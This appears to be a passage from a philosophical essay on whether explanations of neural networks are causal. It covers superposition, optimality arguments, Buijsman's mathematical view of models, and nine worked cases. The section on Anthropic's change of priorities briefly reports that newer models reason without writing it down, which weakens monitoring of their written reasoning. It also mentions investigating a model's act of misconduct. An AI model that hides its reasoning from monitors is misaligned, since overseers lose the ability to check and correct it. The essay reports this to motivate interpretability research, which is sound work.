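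Superposition may have misled researchers in a similar way. Some neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that the network had run out of neurons and was packing unrelated features together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this explanation is wrong. With a changed architecture but the same model size and training data, Cammarata counts 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons as easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the mixtures, they should not have disappeared so easily. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader concepts, such as all cars, instead of arbitrary mixtures.

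Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and what counts as one concept is partly a matter of judgement. The essay challenges the step from "packing would be useful" to "this network is packing". That step was weak because almost any odd mixture of responses would have seemed to confirm that the network was packing. The mathematics of the toy models still holds, since storing rare features in shared dimensions does lower the loss there.

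Cao and Yamins call their approach "methodological adaptationism" and accept that some features of brains may be accidents of history. They defend the approach by pointing out that their networks predicted neural responses that weren't used in training. There are vastly more ways to get such predictions wrong than right, and untrained networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area did worse. This is a reasonable argument, but some of the success must come from the architecture rather than the task. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks with good architectures often predict neural responses well above chance.

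Researchers who study networks can also change the supposed constraint and train again, an option evolutionary biologists mostly lack. Piotrowski and colleagues' theory implied that some hidden processes need two attention heads, which was specific enough that an experiment could have refuted it. Training transformers with one head and with two confirmed the prediction.

A published paper seldom proves that a prediction came before the data, but readers can check how freely the explanation could be adjusted to fit the data. Karkada and colleagues did not adjust their year curves to fit the vectors, whereas Modell and colleagues chose their scale for years after another scale had failed. Simon and colleagues also want a theory's working assumptions about weights and performance to follow eventually from a basic description of training. An explanation that assumes the network reached the optimum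 does not yet meet this requirement.

Circuit research can produce false stories too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. It reports that interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An explanation based on interventions can therefore still be an after-the-fact story, and both kinds of explanation need to be compared with serious alternatives.

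### Choosing between explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the philosophy of science to list virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and an appeal to general laws. An explanation is also better if it is hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve its fit enough to justify the added complexity. Optimality explanations that can switch from one supposed benefit to another do badly by this standard.

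One virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation $E$ accounts for several observations together, beyond what it says about each one separately:

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}.$$

Suppose an account of modular addition gives each of two networks a 50% chance of using waves, and a 45% chance that both do. If the two were independent, the chance that both do would be 25%. If both networks turn out to use waves, the account's co-explanation is $\log(0.45/0.25) \approx 0.59$. An account that describes each network separately has a co-explanation of zero.

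Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that circuit explanations are falsifiable and aim to be accurate, but are weak on co-explanation, on unifying different observations and on general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom have principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. The nine cases fill these gaps. However, the framework does not rank the two kinds of explanation against each other, because it counts an explanation in mechanistic interpretability as valid only if it traces a causal chain inside the model. A proof about the best solution would fail that requirement, whatever its other virtues. Still, they name work on belief states as one possible source of general laws.

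If we still apply the virtues to both kinds of explanation, which kind is better depends on the purpose. For repairing or monitoring a particular model, a circuit that has held up under interventions is better, even if it applies nowhere else, because the work requires accuracy about that model. Predicting whether the next model will have the same flaw requires an explanation that covers both models, so the objective, the data and the course of training matter more.

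Either kind of explanation is useless at its extreme. A record of every calculation behind one output is accurate and causal, but it simplifies nothing and doesn't predict the output for any other input. "The network minimises its loss" is simple and general, but it predicts almost nothing until someone specifies the loss, the data and the limits of the network.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

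*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help AI safety within 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

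The change is evidence that a complete circuit account of a large model is not a realistic near-term goal, at least in the judgement of people who have tried to produce one. It does not weaken the evidence for particular circuits, which comes from separate experiments. It also does not support explanations based on the task or the optimum, because the difficulty of producing a complete circuit account does not show that those explanations are correct.

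Much of the team's new work still requires facts about individual models. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring what they write may catch fewer problems, and the team wants to inspect their activations directly. The team also investigates what led a model to a specific act of misconduct, which no theorem about next-token prediction could determine. But it also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models. Those models have no weights to examine yet, so the predictions will have to come from what researchers know about training and from experiments on earlier models.

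## Whether the explanations in these cases are non-causal

Predicting how training will affect a future model looks like causal reasoning, even when the prediction comes from a theorem. But one philosopher holds that no explanation of a neural network is strictly causal, while others define mechanistic interpretability by its search for causes. They disagree partly because they have different views of what a network is.

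### Networks as mathematical objects

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a machine learning system is an abstract mathematical object, so strictly speaking nothing in it causes anything. Buijsman gives two arguments. First, a trained system approximates a mathematical function, and people who want an explanation want to understand that function, not how a computer chip calculates it. Second, the system is software, and software is not identical to any machine that runs it. A physical run gives the same answers as the abstract system only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. Buijsman takes this condition to show that the abstract system has a different status from the run.

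Buijsman still allows questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most of the faces in their training data had light skin. With more varied data, the gap would have been smaller. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that machine learning systems can meet them. For instance, a change to the training data affects the learned function only through the training procedure.

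Because Buijsman's account does not rely on causes, it needs another way to determine what explains what. Attackers can sometimes infer a system's training data from its behaviour, but the behaviour does not explain the data. Jansson and Saatsi would say that many inputs could have produced the same outcome. Buijsman replies that this no longer holds once one specifies the case in enough detail. For example, if a system refuses someone a loan, existing tools can calculate the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. Buijsman instead bases the direction of explanation on the order of execution. The data must exist before training and the input before the output, so earlier values determine later ones and not the reverse.

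This solution does not work for explanations by constraint. One of Buijsman's examples is a theorem about three definitions of fairness. Suppose that 50% of women and 20% of men carry a disease, and that a test flags 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else, in both groups. The test is fair in two senses, because it has the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate for women and men. But it flags 50% of women and only 26% of men, so it is unfair in a third sense. In general, the share of a group that the test flags is

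$$f + b\,(t - f),$$

where $b$ is the share of carriers, $t$ the share of carriers that the test flags and $f$ the share of non-carriers that it flags. If $b$ differs between the groups, the flagged shares can be equal only when $t = f$, which makes the test useless. No step in this argument happens before any other, so the order of execution cannot give it a direction. Buijsman concludes that different non-causal explanations get their direction from different sources.

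Buijsman's other example is less clearly a constraint. Deep networks often have enough weights to memorise their training data, yet many do well on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's information bottleneck theory explains this by a trade-off between compressing the input and predicting the output. They observed that networks first store more and more information about the input, and later discard much of what they don't need for prediction. The trade-off applies to every method of prediction. But Buijsman also compares two courses of training, saying that networks would have overfitted much more without the later phase. The theory is also unsettled. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, finds several promising proposals for why deep networks generalise but no satisfactory answer.

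### Physical runs

Buijsman accepts that running a program is a causal process, and quotes Erasmus and colleagues, who describe a network's processing of a mammogram as causal. So whether an explanation is causal depends on whether it is about the run or the function the program computes.

Explanations of training can hardly be about the function a network computes. If functions are abstract objects, $f(x) = 3x$ did not come into existence when a network with one weight reached $w = 3$. Training changed a number stored in a computer, and an engineer could have prevented that by changing the data or switching off the machine. Wang and colleagues intervened on a physical process in the ordinary sense when they changed the weight decay and got a network that generalised instead of one that memorised.

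The proviso about malfunctions does not help Buijsman either. Marr's cash register can also fail to add correctly, and addition is as abstract as any function, but the total on the display still has causes. The proviso shows that a machine differs from the function it computes, but not which of the two researchers want to explain.

Buijsman's account of the direction of explanation makes the difficulty worse, because Buijsman holds that for software we can "rely on the asymmetry of causation in these concrete implementations". If the data explain the weights because the data affect the weights in every physical run, the explanation seems to depend on causation. Leaving out the hardware does not by itself make such an explanation non-causal, because causal explanations can also leave out detail, as the example of the square peg and the round hole showed.

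Buijsman's view is much more plausible for questions about a function whose weights are already fixed, such as why the sum of cosines in modular addition gives the right answer the highest score. A mathematician could ask and answer this question even if no one had ever built a network.

### Causes inside a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that neural networks are mathematical objects, but they compare the study of them to natural science, because researchers learn about networks mostly by experiment. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

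1. They are model-level, which means that they concern the network and not the software around it.
2. They are ontic, which means that they refer to real entities and not to convenient idealisations.
3. They are causal-mechanistic, which means that they trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
4. They are falsifiable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations that cite a statistical correlation, a purpose or a general law. By this standard, few of the explanations in the nine cases belong to mechanistic interpretability. But an explanation can fall outside their definition and still be causal. Their example of a non-ontic explanation is Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which weight decay favours whichever circuit produces the same scores with smaller weights. This "efficiency" is not a component of the network, but changing the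 weight decay can change which circuit the network ends up using, so the account cites a cause in Woodward's sense.

Grimsley (2020), in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that causal explanations of deep networks fail altogether. In Woodward's account, an intervention must be surgical, meaning it affects the outcome only through the part it changes. Grimsley claims that this is probably impossible in a deep network, because one node's value cannot be separated from those of so many others. Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights in a network that rated film reviews, and the ratings stayed the same even though the highest weights now fell on words like "was" instead of "waste". They concluded that attention weights do not explain the ratings. Grimsley agrees, but because nobody can make equally precise changes to the rest of the network.

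The objection that experimenters cannot intervene surgically on a network seems wrong. They can set any activation to any value, and in a single pass through the network this affects only the calculations that depend on it. The effects may be hard to interpret, but the intervention is still surgical. A better objection is that one activation can carry several sorts of information, so changing it precisely may still be a very imprecise way to change a concept.

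Grimsley finds non-causal explanations more promising but still inadequate. Graph theory can explain why the walks in Königsberg failed because the graph clearly represents the town. How a network tells strawberries from bananas depends partly on how the fruits differ, and it is not clear how the network's mathematics represents that difference. This is a fair objection to a purely mathematical account of an image classifier. It is a weak objection for modular addition, where the task itself is mathematical. The explanation of the circle of months also avoids the objection because it includes the relevant facts about the world, namely how often people mention things together.

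Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, proposes a statistical alternative based on the philosopher Wesley Salmon's model of explanation. In this model, one explains an outcome by sorting cases into classes within which no further information would change the outcome's probability. Räz proves that such a sorting is equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic, the most compressed summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to a given quantity. For example, to estimate a coin's bias from ten tosses, one needs the number of heads but not their order. Räz connects Salmon's model to deep networks through the information bottleneck, which generalises the minimal sufficient statistic.

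Räz calls the resulting explanations "general, mathematical, and subcausal". "Subcausal" seems apt, because statistical relevance is weaker than causation. For example, ice cream sales are higher when shark attacks are more common, but the attacks do not explain the sales. An account of the best summary describes what an ideal network would keep. It therefore still needs an account of training to explain why a real network keeps it.

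### The nine cases

Three tests can help decide whether an explanation is causal: whether an intervention could change the explaining fact, whether the explanation still works in reverse, and whether adding causal detail improves it. In most of the nine cases, the tests give different results for different parts of the explanation.

| Case | What an intervention could change | What nothing could change | Verdict |
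|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Weight decay, starting weights | Which functions a shift multiplies by a number | Non-causal for why waves suit the task, hybrid for why networks learn them |
| Group composition | The group, starting weights | The group's irreducible representations | Hybrid, but non-causal for the weights of invariant networks |
| Months and years | The text | The eigenvectors of a circulant table | Causal, with a theorem as the link |
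| Hidden processes | The process, the number of attention heads | Which histories an optimal predictor must tell apart | Non-causal for ideal predictors, hybrid for trained ones |
| Superposition | How often features occur, the width | Which arrangement has the lowest loss | Hybrid |
| In-context learning | The number of training tasks | The best prediction for given tasks | Hybrid |
| Order of learning | The data, starting weights, optimiser | The solutions of the growth equations | Causal |
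| Language model errors | The text, later training | The bound on errors for a calibrated model | Hybrid |
| Parity | Whether the model writes down intermediate steps | The sensitivity of parity | Hybrid |

The order of learning is the clearest causal case. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update so that all of its independent directions have equal strength. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns every mode at the same speed, so it finishes the weak modes first. The time to learn a mode of strength $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt s$, so a mode of strength 1 takes half as long as one of strength 4. Gradient descent learns the stronger mode first.

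Dragutinović and colleagues also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct digit. They then tested the classifiers on images where the pixel and the digit disagreed. The network trained by stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Both had seen the same data, so the optimiser caused the difference. Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, is another cause. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that the noise from small batches restores one-by-one learning under Muon.

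The explanation of the months is also causal, because the text produces the circle through training. If people wrote about every month in the same way, the circle should disappear. The explanation also works in only one direction, as expected of a causal explanation. With enough dimensions, one can recover the table of co-occurrences from the vectors, but the vectors do not explain how people write. The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months, which is consistent with a causal explanation because it shows that the other seasonal words were enough to cause the circle.

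No intervention could change the facts at the other extreme, such as the algebra of waves or expressivity theorems about what networks can represent. One such theorem is that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. Räz calls these theorems how-possibly explanations, because training may never find the weights in the proof. Chiang and Cholak's construction for parity is another how-possibly explanation.

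Optimality explanations fall between causal and non-causal ones. Nothing could change which of two arrangements has the lower loss under given conditions, but whether training reaches the better one depends on causes. When training does reach it, as with simplified word embeddings, the optimality explanation shortens a causal one, much like Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios. The optimum cannot explain the outcome if training doesn't reach it, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments with many training tasks.

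### What the theorem contributes

Most of these explanations are hybrids, in which a theorem connects an outcome to something an engineer could change. They may still be causal even though the hardest step is mathematical, because the theorem may only let us infer the effect from the cause. Physicists likewise need mathematics to calculate a pendulum's period from its length, but the length is still a cause of the period.

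That seems right for the size of the circle of months, which depends on how slowly co-occurrence falls as the interval between months grows. It is less convincing for the waves, which appear however quickly co-occurrence falls, as long as co-occurrence depends only on the interval. The theorem explains what different texts that meet this condition have in common, just as the argument from the torus explains what different double pendulums have in common.

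A defender of causal explanation can reply that the symmetry is itself a cause, since breaking it would distort the waves. "May" is out of place in the word embeddings for roughly this reason. The reply is correct, and it explains why this text produced waves when another might not. But it doesn't explain why symmetry leads to waves, and no experiment could, because the connection is mathematically necessary. The theorem explains that connection as well as letting us infer the waves, though this is a narrower fact than why language models put months on a circle.

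### Pluralists and mechanists

Räz is a pluralist who expects explanations of machine learning to be of several kinds. Philosophers do not agree on a theory of scientific explanation, so fitting one of their theories does not show that an explanation is good. Räz suggests sorting explanations by which part of machine learning they explain and which part they use to explain it. For example, one can explain a single output using the model alone, or the whole learned function using the model and its training procedure. On this view, the nine cases need not all have the same form of explanation.

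Mechanists want a more unified approach. Kästner and Crook argue that explaining AI systems piece by piece fails to show how they work as a whole. They argue that safety requires understanding the whole system, so researchers should look for mechanisms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that anyone trying to reverse-engineer a network makes causal commitments and should specify the variables and interventions involved. A mechanist can accept every theorem in the nine cases as a description of how training works.

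That answer is weakest for Marchetti and colleagues' theorem about invariant networks, which holds however the network was trained. Details of training might explain how a network became invariant, but they add nothing to the theorem's explanation of its weights. The pluralists therefore have a slightly stronger argument. Still, nearly every explanation of why a trained network has some feature needs a causal part, and accepting several kinds of explanation does not justify leaving it out.

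In practice, the label "non-causal" matters much less than whether anyone can change the fact that explains the behaviour. Developers substantially reduced the gap in facial recognition by adding more darker-skinned faces to the training data. But when groups have different shares of carriers, no amount of data will make a useful test satisfy all three definitions of fairness, so someone has to decide which definition to give up.

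A causal claim about training requires evidence from changing the training, while applying a theorem to a network requires evidence that the theorem's assumptions hold for that network. The assumptions of Hahn's theorem about hard attention do not hold for ordinary transformers, which use soft attention.
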